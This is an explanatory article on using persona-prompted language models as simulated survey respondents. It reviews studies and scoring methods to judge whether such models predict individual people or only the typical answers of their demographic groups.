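# Persona prompting and individual prediction: do language models answer as the person or as the person's demographic group?

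## What persona prompting is and what it would mean to predict a person

Persona prompting means giving a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a description of a person and asking it to answer questions as that person. Researchers usually base the description on a real survey respondent so that they can compare the model's answers with that person's. The description may contain a few demographic facts or hundreds of the person's earlier answers. A model that uses one real person's data to answer in their place is called a digital twin, and a set of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample.

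A model's answer can match a person's for several reasons. The model may have used information particular to that person. It may have answered as a typical Republican pensioner would, and the person happens to be one. Or it may have given the answer that nearly everyone gives to that question. Only in the first case does the model predict the person in any interesting sense.

### From a survey record to a prompt

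Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published every step of how they built their personas. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over four waves, taking roughly two and a half hours per person. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and classic behavioural experiments. For each participant, they compiled a record of every question the person saw, the answer options and the person's answer. They then removed the questions they planned to test the model on, so that it couldn't copy the answers. The rest of the record, as plain text, became the persona. They instructed the model to answer a new survey question as the person in the profile and to stay consistent with that person's earlier answers. Software converted the reply into the survey's number codes so that they could compare it with the person's actual answer.

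Here is a short invented prompt for an invented respondent, Carol:

> The profile below describes a survey respondent. Answer the new question as this person would. Reply with one number.
>
> Region: Midwest. Sex: female. Age: 50–64. Education: high school. Religion: Protestant. Party: Republican. Political views: conservative. Family income: $50,000–$75,000.
>
> Earlier answers: "I would accept some inconvenience to live in a greener way": 5 of 5, agree strongly. "I often run short of money before payday": 2 of 5, disagree a little.
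>
> New question: Should the state pay part of the cost of solar panels on private homes? 1 = strongly oppose, 5 = strongly support.

The new question and its scale together are called an item. The prompt contains a very small full persona, made up of demographics and the person's own earlier answers. Removing the earlier answers leaves a demographics-only persona. Removing the demographics as well leaves an empty persona, which shows what the model answers by default. Real full personas are much longer. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of the same participants with about 128,000 characters of personal record in each prompt.

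The wording varies a lot. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" as an example of the demographic style. Other researchers write the profile in the first person, or lay out the person's earlier answers as an interview. According to *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), the demographic style was still a popular way to replace human respondents in mid-2025. Morris wrote that white paper for Verasight, a firm that surveys human respondents and so has a stake in the matter.

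Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that a demographics-only persona stands for a segment of the population, while a twin stands for one real person. Researchers can combine twins into any segment, but they cannot split a segment into the people who belong to it. That is a good reason to prefer twins, provided they work. The name "twin" describes what goes into the prompt, and a model can receive 500 of Carol's answers and still reply as it would for any conservative Midwesterner.

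### Who uses simulated respondents

Survey researchers would like to fill in skipped answers or reach people who rarely take part in surveys. A more modest use is the pilot study, where researchers test question wordings on simulated respondents before paying human ones. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for such cautious work, because in exploratory research, finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false leads.

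Companies sell the same thing. Toubia and colleagues list ten firms that offered silicon samples for customer research by 2025, including the large pollster Ipsos. YouGov (2026) markets digital twins to businesses. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Simile, a start-up in this field, raised $100 million in February 2026. Political campaigns are another market. Karpas (2026) discusses focus groups made up only of simulated voters in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*.

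The Pew Research Center's tests of synthetic surveys give buyers some reason for caution. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys using digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. We would expect such errors from a model that relies on group membership, but poor estimates for groups do not by themselves show how the model treats individuals.

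### The first silicon samples

The method goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who worked with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. They started from a sampling problem. The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of Americans, so a model that has learned from their text gives a skewed answer when somebody simply asks it how Americans vote. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the backgrounds of real respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and had GPT-3 produce an answer for each background. With $V$ for the vote and $B$ for a background, the idea is

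$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

The survey supplies $P(B)$, how common each background is in the population. The model supplies $P(V \mid B)$, how people with that background vote. Neither term describes an individual. Two respondents with the same background get the same prompt, so any difference between their simulated answers comes from the randomness with which the model picks its words.

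In their study of voting, the background consisted of up to ten facts, including race, gender, age, party, ideology, church attendance and home state. GPT-3 then completed a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". Trump's overall predicted share was fairly close to his share among the respondents. For 2016 it was 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the respondents. For 2020, after the model's training data ended, the figures were 47.2% and 41.2%.

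Argyle and colleagues also compared each simulated vote with the matching respondent's vote, and the two agreed in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the year. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans but only 53% to 62% among independents who lean towards neither party, where random guessing would give 50%. Argyle and colleagues reply, fairly, that these independents are hard for anyone to predict. Still, high agreement on a question like this doesn't establish that the model predicts individuals. The prompt included the respondent's party, and strong Republicans vote Republican, so the model would give the same answer whether it followed the person or the group.

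In another study, which went beyond voting, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and had it produce the twelfth. This is also a natural method for filling in a skipped answer. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reuses it with 500 of the respondents. Argyle and colleagues tested whether answers to pairs of questions were as strongly associated in the simulated data as in the human data. They nearly were, with an average difference of −0.026 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. They did not score the answers person by person, and they warned that their results do not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

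That warning is easily lost in a summary. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same study as evidence that GPT-3 can be a fairly calibrated predictor of an individual's answer. But a model can be calibrated without being able to tell individuals apart. If 60% of people with Carol's background support the solar subsidy, a model that gives every one of them a 60% chance of supporting it is perfectly calibrated.

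### Three levels at which a simulation can be right

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, start from a piece of arithmetic. Any answer equals the average human answer to the item, the item mean, plus the person's deviation from it. If person $p$ gives answer $z_{pi}$ to item $i$, then

$$z_{pi} = \bar{z}_i + d_{pi}.$$

A simulation has item-mean fidelity if its average prediction for an item matches $\bar{z}_i$. For distributional fidelity, its predictions must also have the same spread and shape around that average as the human answers. Individual fidelity is stricter, requiring the predicted deviation for each person to match that person's $d_{pi}$.

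Suppose four invented people answer the solar question, and three simulations try to reproduce them.

| | Carol | Diane | Ed | Frank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Simulation with every person right | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The same predictions, shuffled | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The item mean for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The shuffled row has the correct average and spread, with one person at each of 1, 2, 4 and 5, but every prediction is matched to the wrong person. Evidence about averages and distributions therefore cannot establish that a simulation gets individuals right. The last row has the correct average and no spread, yet its predictions are off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3 for the shuffled row. A simulation that ignores differences between people can therefore look more accurate by this measure than one that reproduces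 the full range of answers but assigns them to the wrong people.

Ahn and colleagues ran this shuffle on the predictions that Peng and colleagues had released for their twins. Before the shuffle, the squared correlation between the human and predicted deviations was 4.44%. They then reassigned each participant's predictions to another participant in the same study, repeating this 10,000 times, and the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036%. The predictions are therefore linked to the individuals who supplied the personas, but only weakly.

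But the result does not show that the predictions are linked to the person rather than to the person's demographic group. Shuffling across all participants assigns Republicans' predictions to Democrats and old people's to young people, so the correlation would collapse even for a model that used only demographics. A stricter test would shuffle predictions only among people with the same demographics. This would make a model that follows the person less accurate, but would not affect one that follows the group, because its predictions for those people are interchangeable.

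Most published tests don't check whether predictions match individual people. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply simulated respondents. By their criteria, 35 checked only item means, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared the predictions with each participant's answers across multiple questions. The first two groups, 46 papers in all, tested properties that would stay the same if the predictions were shuffled among participants. Such tests are enough for a company that wants to know what share of homeowners would support a subsidy, since errors about Carol and Diane that cancel out don't affect the average, but not for someone who wants to predict Carol's answer to the question she skipped.

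### The person, the group or the average answer

A hypothetical example helps compare the rival accounts of a persona-prompted model. Carol and Diane have identical demographics: both are conservative Republican women from the Midwest, of the same age, faith, schooling and income. Carol strongly supports the subsidy (5) and Diane strongly opposes it (1). The average is 3 across the whole population and 2 among women like them.

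A model that follows the average answer gives 3 for Carol, for Diane and for a young Democrat in California. A model that follows the group gives 2 for both Carol and Diane and a higher number for the Californian. A model that follows the person gives 5 for Carol and 1 for Diane. With a demographics-only persona, a model could give those last two answers only by luck, because the prompts for Carol and Diane are identical. A test can therefore distinguish following the person from following the group only when the model has a full persona and the people in the test share their demographics but not their opinions.

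A model that ignores the persona gives its default answer, the one it gives with an empty persona, which may not be the average human answer. Peng and colleagues compare this default to a prior in Bayesian statistics, a starting belief that new information should shift. On this view, the accounts differ by degree, and the question becomes how far Carol's demographics shift the answer from the default and how much further her own record shifts it.

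A model's answers can also partly reflect the individual. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographics-only personas might produce 3 for both, while full personas might produce 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so the average error is the same, but the full personas rank the two people correctly. Whether that counts as predicting them depends on whether one needs to know their order or their actual ratings.

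A persona can only inform answers to questions related to what it records, as Ahn and colleagues point out. Carol's invented record includes a strong statement about living in a greener way, so a model hardly needs to understand her to predict her answer about solar panels. If the new question were whether a company should let an algorithm screen job applicants, nothing in her prompt would bear on it directly, and a model that had just predicted different answers for Carol and Diane on solar panels might well predict the same answer for both.

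## How agreement between a model and a person is scored

Researchers can score the agreement between a model's answers and people's own in several ways. Their choice of score heavily affects their conclusion, because a predictor that gives the same answers for everyone scores high on some common measures.

### Two predictors with the same accuracy

Three people answer two items on a scale from 1 to 7. Predictor M predicts the item mean for everyone, which is 4 for item A and 6 for item B. Predictor P predicts each person's answer minus 1.

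| | Item A: human | M | P | Item B: human | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

P represents a model that tells people apart but is always off by the same amount. No real model could work like P, because P needs the answers in advance.

The most common score for rating scales is accuracy, which compares the average size of the error with the length of the scale:

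$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{\text{scale range}}.$$

The range here is 7 − 1 = 6. P misses by 1 every time. M misses by 2, 0 and 2 on item A and by 1, 0 and 1 on item B, so its average miss is also 1. Both predictors therefore have an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Peng and colleagues scored their twins this way. A prediction scores well if it is close to the person's answer, whatever the reason, so predicting the item mean scores well for nearly everyone when most people give similar answers.

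Distance has no meaning for a question about religious affiliation, for example, so researchers sometimes count exact matches instead. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. M and P tie when scored by distance, but M scores higher on exact matches, with two of the six answers right to P's none, even though M cannot tell people apart.

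An average error also doesn't show which people the model gets wrong. M is exactly right about Person 2, who is average on both items, and wrong about the other two. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a five-point scale, but it was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest openness scores and 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. We'd expect this from a model that describes nearly everyone as open.

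*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a regression slope for a similar purpose, measuring how the error (prediction minus human answer) changes as the human answer rises. Within each item, P's slope is 0 and M's is −1, because M overshoots low answers and undershoots high ones. Both this slope and the split into low and high scorers should be interpreted with caution, because an extreme answer is often partly a fluke. Even an ideal predictor of people's settled views would tend to miss such an answer on the side nearer the average.

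### Correlation across questions and across people

A correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (perfectly in step). Researchers can compute it across the questions one person answered, or across the people who answered one question:

$$r_p = \mathrm{Corr}_i(z_{pi}, \hat z_{pi}), \qquad r_i = \mathrm{Corr}_p(z_{pi}, \hat z_{pi}).$$

Here $\hat z_{pi}$ is the model's prediction of the answer $z_{pi}$.

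Across questions, M's predictions have a correlation of 1 with each person's answers, even though M used no information about any of them. Person 1, for example, answered 2 and then 5, while M predicted 4 and then 6, so both series rise. With only two items, a correlation can't fall between −1 and 1, but the problem remains with a hundred items if people broadly agree on which ones to give higher answers to.

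When the correlation is calculated across people, it is undefined for M, which gives the same prediction for all three. Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. P puts the three people in the right order, evenly spaced, and gets 1 on both items.

The difference is large in real data. In the latest version of their study, Park and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. They compared simulated and actual scores on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The average correlation was 0.83 across the five traits within each person, but 0.56 across people within each trait. Participants also played five economic games in which they decided, for example, how much money to give to a stranger. For the games, the average correlation was 0.48 within each person and 0.11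 across people.

For the games, the choice of correlation reverses a ranking. Simulations given only demographics scored higher than the interview simulations across games (0.56) but lower across people (0.04). Park and colleagues explain that the correlation across games largely reflects knowledge of which games elicit larger amounts. Peng and colleagues explain that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than they did because Park's team correlated across questions, while their own team correlated across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports both correlations for the same twins, which avoids the confusion.

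Correlation across people ignores constant errors, so a model that gets every answer wrong by the same amount still scores 1. The result also depends on who is in the sample. A model that uses only party membership will score well on a partisan question if the sample contains Democrats and Republicans, but will show no correlation if it contains only Republicans.

Di Cursi and colleagues prefer to measure agreement by the size of the errors rather than by correlation. They argue that on a five-point scale, where scores bunch in the middle and predictions vary little, a correlation can be low even though the errors are small. That is true, but a test of individual prediction should detect predictions that hardly vary between people.

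### Subtracting the item mean

Ahn and colleagues combine all people and items in one score that gives no credit for item means. They square the correlation between the human deviations $d_{pi}$ and the predicted ones, which they measure from the same human item mean:

$$\hat d_{pi} = \hat z_{pi} - \bar z_i, \qquad R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \mathrm{Corr}^2_{(p,i)}(d_{pi}, \hat d_{pi}).$$

In the example, the human deviations are −2, 0 and 2 on item A and −1, 0 and 1 on item B. M's predicted deviations are all zero, so M explains none of the variation in the human deviations. P's predicted deviations are −3, −1 and 1 on item A and −2, −1 and 0 on item B. Each is 1 below the human deviation, so P's de-meaned R² is 1.

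Squaring a correlation makes a weak relationship look weaker. A correlation of 0.2 becomes 4%, so an $r$ from one paper is not directly comparable with an $R^2$ from another.

The score can also fall when a model's errors differ between items. A third predictor that is 1 too low on item A and exactly right on item B has smaller errors than P, but its de-meaned R² is only 0.87, because an offset that varies between items lowers the pooled correlation. Ahn and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the model's own item means from its predictions instead. The score for Peng and colleagues' twins rose only from 4.44% to 5.70%, so the offsets weren't the main reason it was low.

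### What psychologists found about judging others

Psychologists had the same problem with human judges. In the mid-twentieth century, they measured how well people understood others by asking them to predict others' questionnaire answers and adding up the differences between the predicted and actual answers. Cronbach's 1955 paper, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that such a total combines several separate abilities.

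Any answer is the sum of the overall average $m$, the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower ($u_p$), the item's tendency to receive higher or lower answers ($v_i$), and a remainder specific to that person and item ($w_{pi}$). The predictions split in the same way, and the mean squared error is then the sum of four separate errors:

$$\overline{(\hat z_{pi} - z_{pi})^2} = (\hat m - m)^2 + \overline{(\hat u_p - u_p)^2} + \overline{(\hat v_i - v_i)^2} + \overline{(\hat w_{pi} - w_{pi})^2}.$$

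Applied to M and P, this gives:

| Cronbach's component | What the judge has to get right | M's error | P's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The average of all answers | 0 | 1 |
| Differential elevation | Who gives higher answers in general | 1.50 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items get higher answers | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | Who departs from their usual level on which item | 0.17 | 0 |
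| Total squared error | | 1.67 | 1 |

M has perfect stereotype accuracy, and all of its error concerns differences between people. P's error is entirely elevation. M's value for differential accuracy is 0.17 because Person 1 is 2 points below the mean on item A but only 1 point below on item B, and Person 3 is 2 points above on A but only 1 above on B. A general tendency to give low or high answers can't explain this difference between the items.

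Cronbach uses "stereotype" to mean a picture of the typical person in the whole sample, not a belief about a demographic group. A model that follows a person's demographic group can therefore still reduce the errors in the "differential" rows and raise its de-meaned R² and its correlation across people.

Cronbach also worked with Goldine Gleser on comparing two profiles, such as one person's actual and predicted scores on five traits. Cronbach and Gleser (1952), in *Similarity between persons and related problems of profile analysis report No. 2*, and in an article the following year, treated this problem of similarity. The difference between two profiles has three parts: level, spread and pattern. With $m_p$ for the average of a person's scores, $s_p$ for their standard deviation and $r_p$ for the correlation across questions, the mean squared difference is

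$$(\hat m_p - m_p)^2 + (\hat s_p - s_p)^2 + 2\hat s_p s_p(1 - r_p).$$

The first term measures the error in level and the second the error in spread. The last term measures the error in pattern, meaning which scores are high and which are low, and is the only one that contains the correlation.

Park and colleagues used this split to explain why two scores disagreed. Simulations built from interviews and simulations built from survey answers reproduced the pattern of people's Big Five traits about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But the mean absolute error was 0.57 for interviews and 0.49 for surveys. The interview simulations exaggerated the gaps between a person's high and low traits and misjudged the person's overall level more than the survey simulations did, and the correlation measures neither error.

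A model can match even the pattern of a person's scores without knowing anything specific to that person, because people's profiles resemble one another. Among Di Cursi and colleagues' Facebook users, the median score was 3.75 for agreeableness and 2.60 for neuroticism. A model that rates everyone as more agreeable than neurotic will get that part of most profiles right. To account for this, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean before correlating, a step they take from later research on profile similarity.

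### Scoring probabilities

A model can also give a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. The usual measure is then the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let $q_n$ be the predicted probability of "yes" for person $n$, and let $o_n$ be 1 if the person says yes and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(q_n - o_n)^2.$$

For questions with more options, researchers add up the squared differences over the options. A perfect forecast scores 0.

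If six of ten people with Carol's background support the solar subsidy, a model that gives each of the ten a 60% chance of support has a Brier score of 0.24. A second model uses their earlier answers to give five of them an 80% chance and the other five a 40% chance. If four of the first five and two of the other five support the subsidy, this model's Brier score is 0.20. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguishes people who are more likely to support the subsidy from those who are less likely to.

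The Brier skill score expresses this improvement relative to a reference forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\text{BS}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The second model's skill score relative to the 60% forecast is 1 − 0.20/0.24, or about 0.17. Park and colleagues tested 200 participants and used each item's answer distribution in the sample as the reference. The demographic simulations, which had the least information about individuals, were the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.0001, but their skill score was 0.03. Simulations that had both interviews and survey answers had a slightly higher calibration error, 0.0014, and a skill score of 0.28.

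### What to compare a score with

An accuracy of 0.75 should be judged against the accuracy of a predictor that has no information about the person. Random answers to the two items in the example would have an expected accuracy of 0.627, and Peng and colleagues found almost the same value, 0.629, for random answers across their studies. Random answers score this high because they are rarely very far off on a bounded scale, so an accuracy well above zero can still reflect no knowledge of the person.

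The item mean is a stronger baseline. Ahn and colleagues divide the participants into five groups and predict each group's answers from the averages of the other four, so nobody's own answer is used to predict it. The best single answer to predict for everyone depends on the score. The mean minimizes squared error, the median minimizes absolute error, and the most common answer produces the most exact matches. Park and colleagues count exact matches, so they use the most common answer. This baseline gets 59.3% of their General Social Survey items right, compared with 35% for random guessing and 60.4% for simulations based on demographics.

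The item mean serves as a baseline to show whether a score could have come about without any information about the person, so it doesn't matter where the averages came from. It could be seen as having an unfair advantage, because it needs human answers to the question being predicted. Those answers are often unavailable in practice, and anyone who had them might not bother with a simulation. Park and colleagues also tried the most common answers from the public 2022 survey, which their own participants had no part in. These were right 56.3% of the time on the 132 items that could be compared.

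A baseline with an empty persona needs no human answers, and any improvement over it must come from the information in the persona. Di Cursi and colleagues ran this check by leaving out the Facebook posts. Gemma, a small open model from Google, had an average error of 0.49 for openness with the posts and 0.47 without them.

The same study's main baseline, random draws from a published distribution of personality scores, had an error of 0.68. Gemma's error was much lower, with or without the posts, but random draws are easy to beat. If people's scores follow a bell curve, guessing a random score from that curve gives an average error about 41% larger than always guessing the mean. Some of a model's advantage over random draws may therefore come only from giving answers that vary less.

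An empty persona's correlation across people isn't always zero. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's default answer changed with the version. A small positive correlation can therefore reflect the wording a person saw, which is a good reason to report this baseline for correlations as well as accuracy.

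Comparing a full persona with a demographics-only persona tests whether the model predicts the person's answers or just the group's. If adding hundreds of Carol's earlier answers doesn't improve the score, the model either didn't use them or got nothing from them beyond what her demographics already suggested. The result can depend on which score is used. In Peng and colleagues' studies, full personas had a higher correlation across people than demographics-only personas but were not significantly more accurate.

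A regression fitted to human answers shows what a conventional statistical method can get out of the same personal records. Ahn and colleagues use ridge regression. For each item, it finds weights $\beta_i$ that link the facts in a person's record, $x_p$, to that person's deviation from the item mean:

$$\min_{\beta_i} \; \sum_{p} (d_{pi} - x_p^{\top}\beta_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta_i \rVert^2.$$

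The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small so that the regression doesn't fit coincidences among hundreds of facts. Ahn and colleagues fit the regression to some participants and test it on others. It learns from other people's answers to the target item, which the language model isn't given, so they treat it as a reference rather than a competitor on equal terms. If the regression does much better than the language model, the record contained useful information about the person's answer, at least for anyone who knows how other people's records relate to their answers.

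The accuracy of such a baseline depends on how many people it learns from. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, another conventional method, to predict each survey item from a person's other answers and demographics. With 25 people's answers to the target item, the trees were right 57.6% of the time, which is worse than giving everyone the most common answer. Accuracy rose to 69.8% with 200 people and 72.6% with about 840. A claim that a model "matches supervised learning" therefore means little without the number of people in the training data.

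### Dividing by retest consistency

People don't reproduce their own answers perfectly when researchers ask them again some weeks later. It seems unfair to expect a model to agree with Carol more often than Carol agrees with herself, so many studies divide by her retest consistency:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the model}}{\text{accuracy of the person's own repeated answers}}.$$

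If the three people in the example reproduce their answers with an accuracy of 0.90, M and P both have a normalized accuracy of 0.93, and random answers have 0.70. Dividing by 0.90 raises every score by the same factor, so it doesn't remove the part of M's score that comes from item means. Item means also contribute to the accuracy of repeated answers. Carol's second set of answers resembles her first partly because she has stable opinions, and partly because nearly everyone answers some questions the same way.

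To remove that credit, one has to subtract the baseline from both the model's accuracy and the person's:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{model}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{baseline}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{retest}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

This is the share of the gap between the baseline and the person's own consistency that the model closes. M now correctly scores 0, but P also scores 0 because its accuracy equals M's. Subtracting the baseline corrects the scale's starting point, but accuracy still doesn't measure whether a model tells people apart.

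How well a score reflects individual prediction depends on the baseline. Toubia and colleagues' twins reached 88% of retest accuracy, and Park and colleagues' interview simulations also have a normalized accuracy of 0.88 on the General Social Survey. But when Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' evaluation, the item-mean baseline reached 92.6% of retest accuracy and the twins 89.0%. The twins therefore fell short of the baseline by nearly half the size of the gap between the baseline and the retest. In Park and colleagues' data, the most common answer reaches only about 75% of retest accuracy, and the interview simulations close about half of the gap. Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, with a normalized accuracy of 0.77, close about 5% of it.

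The two ratios are also defined differently. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches and retested people after two weeks. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses and retested people after about four weeks. People are usually less consistent over a longer interval, which by itself raises the ratio for the same model. When most people give the same answer to a question, both the baseline and the retest score are higher.

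A normalized score can depend on the order of the arithmetic. For the Big Five traits, Park and colleagues report a correlation across traits of 0.86 for their best simulations and 0.95 for people's own retest. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, but their normalized value is 1.00, probably because they divided person by person and then averaged. That order lets a few inconsistent people with very high ratios raise the average. A score called "normalized" may also involve no retest at all. Ahn and colleagues use "normalized accuracy" for plain accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100.

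Retest accuracy is not a true ceiling either, because Carol's second answer contains fluctuations of its own. A model that predicted her settled opinion could match her first answer better than her second answer does, and its normalized accuracy would then exceed 1.

Correcting for inconsistent answers makes more sense when the score is a correlation across people, because item means don't affect it. The standard method, Spearman's correction, divides the correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. One is the correlation between people's original and retest answers, and the other is the correlation between the model's answers from two runs. For the interview simulations in the economic games, this raised the correlation across people from 0.11 to 0.19. Inconsistent human answers explain some of the weak agreement in the games, but the simulations would still predict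 individual choices poorly even if people were perfectly consistent.

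## What a demographic label does to the model's answers

A model prompted with only a person's demographics can at best predict the typical answer of that person's group. On most survey questions, the typical answer poorly predicts any one member's answer, because answers vary far more within a group than the averages differ between groups.

### The limit on demographic prediction

Suppose 60% of one group supports the solar subsidy and 40% of another, equally large group does. A newspaper would call a 20-point gap large. But someone who knows only which group a person belongs to will guess that person's answer correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Statisticians call the share of the variation that lies between groups η² (eta squared):

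$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between group averages}}{\text{variation between group averages} + \text{variation within groups}}.$$

If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance is 0.01 between the groups and 0.24 within them, so a predictor that uses only group membership can explain at most 4% of the total variance (η² = 0.04).

Real values are often this low. In the General Social Survey, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026, *When Synthetic Users Fail*) found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks (measured by η²). Several facts together usually predict answers only slightly better than one. Chuyao Wang (2026, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*) fitted a regression with five demographic predictors to answers from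 the European Social Survey. The median correlation with people's answers within a country was 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation. If the answers followed a bell curve, such a predictor would put two random people from the same country in the right order about 57% of the time. Hu and Collier (2024, *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*) had already reported that demographic variables explain little of the variation in individual answers.

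Language models don't reach this limit. Chen and colleagues compared four models with a simple lookup, which gives each person the most common answer among other people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time. The best model tied with it, and a regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%. The lookup had an advantage because it used human answers to the same questions, which the models didn't have. Still, a model that had learned from its training text how demographics relate to opinions should have come closer.

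The errors also occur on questions that demographics predict unusually well. Party strongly predicts whether an American approves of Donald Trump, yet in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* a model given demographic personas predicted approval for about 20% of the real respondents who disapproved of him.

The models also don't reliably get the groups right. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. Ignoring demographics and giving every group the survey's overall average would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

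### Country averages without individuals

Wang's study of the European Social Survey shows how a label can improve averages while barely improving predictions for individuals. Wang drew 685 respondents from each of 30 countries and had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answer 42 items as each respondent. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The results below are for Qwen, which did better.

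When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between the simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding one sentence that named the country raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also produced 0.52, and a profile of 20 facts produced 0.44, so the facts about respondents did not improve the ranking of countries beyond what the name achieved.

Within countries, the mean correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.027. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the model would rank two people from the same country correctly 51% of the time. Asking Qwen to predict the person's answer, rather than to answer as the person, made no detectable difference.

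Comparing 0.027 with the regression's 0.21 is somewhat unfair, because a regression predicts the average answer for people with certain demographics, whereas Wang sampled a single, partly random answer from the model. When Wang repeated the run, 95% of the within-country variation in the model's answers was random. By the logic of Spearman's correction, averaging many runs would raise the correlation to roughly 0.027/√0.05, or 0.12. This rough estimate is still little more than half the regression's correlation, even though the model was given 20 facts and the regression used only five predictors.

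Accurate country averages also don't mean that the model predicts individuals accurately. Across the 42 items, the simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel, but the correlation across people was 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel. A simpler way to estimate a country's averages is to use the mean of its neighbours' survey averages, which was closer to the real value than the model's answers on 41 of the 42 items.

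Wang also tested wrong labels by naming another country in every respondent's profile and keeping the other facts the same, so a Finn's profile might name Greece. On items whose scale runs in the expected direction, the median correlation between the model's answers and the averages of the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the true name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The model clearly used the name, but its answers hardly matched the named country any better than the real one.

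Wang concludes that the label works as a country-level assumption that details about the respondent don't change. The results with swapped labels support only part of that. If the label alone determined the averages, Finns with a Greek label should have matched Greece about as well as real Greeks did. They didn't, so the other facts in the profile must have moved the answers too, though not towards what the individuals had said.

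The model ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 items, and another of Wang's experiments shows that it had useful associations with the countries but read some of the scales the wrong way round. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, for example, the correlation with the real country averages was −0.82. Ten of the 11 items had reversed scales, which run against the direction of the question, and the prompts gave only a range of numbers without saying what the ends meant. For 22 items, Wang varied whether the prompt named the country and whether it described the ends of the scale in words. Without the descriptions, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary items and worsened it on reversed ones. With them, naming the country improved the ranking on all the ordinary items and on 8 of the 10 reversed items in the main comparison.

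Describing the ends of the scale also raised the median correlation across people from 0.010 to 0.079 on these items. Nothing else Wang tried improved individual prediction. Some of the failure to predict individuals therefore came from how the prompt presented the scale. Repeated runs with properly described scales would be a fairer test.

### Replacing a person's profile

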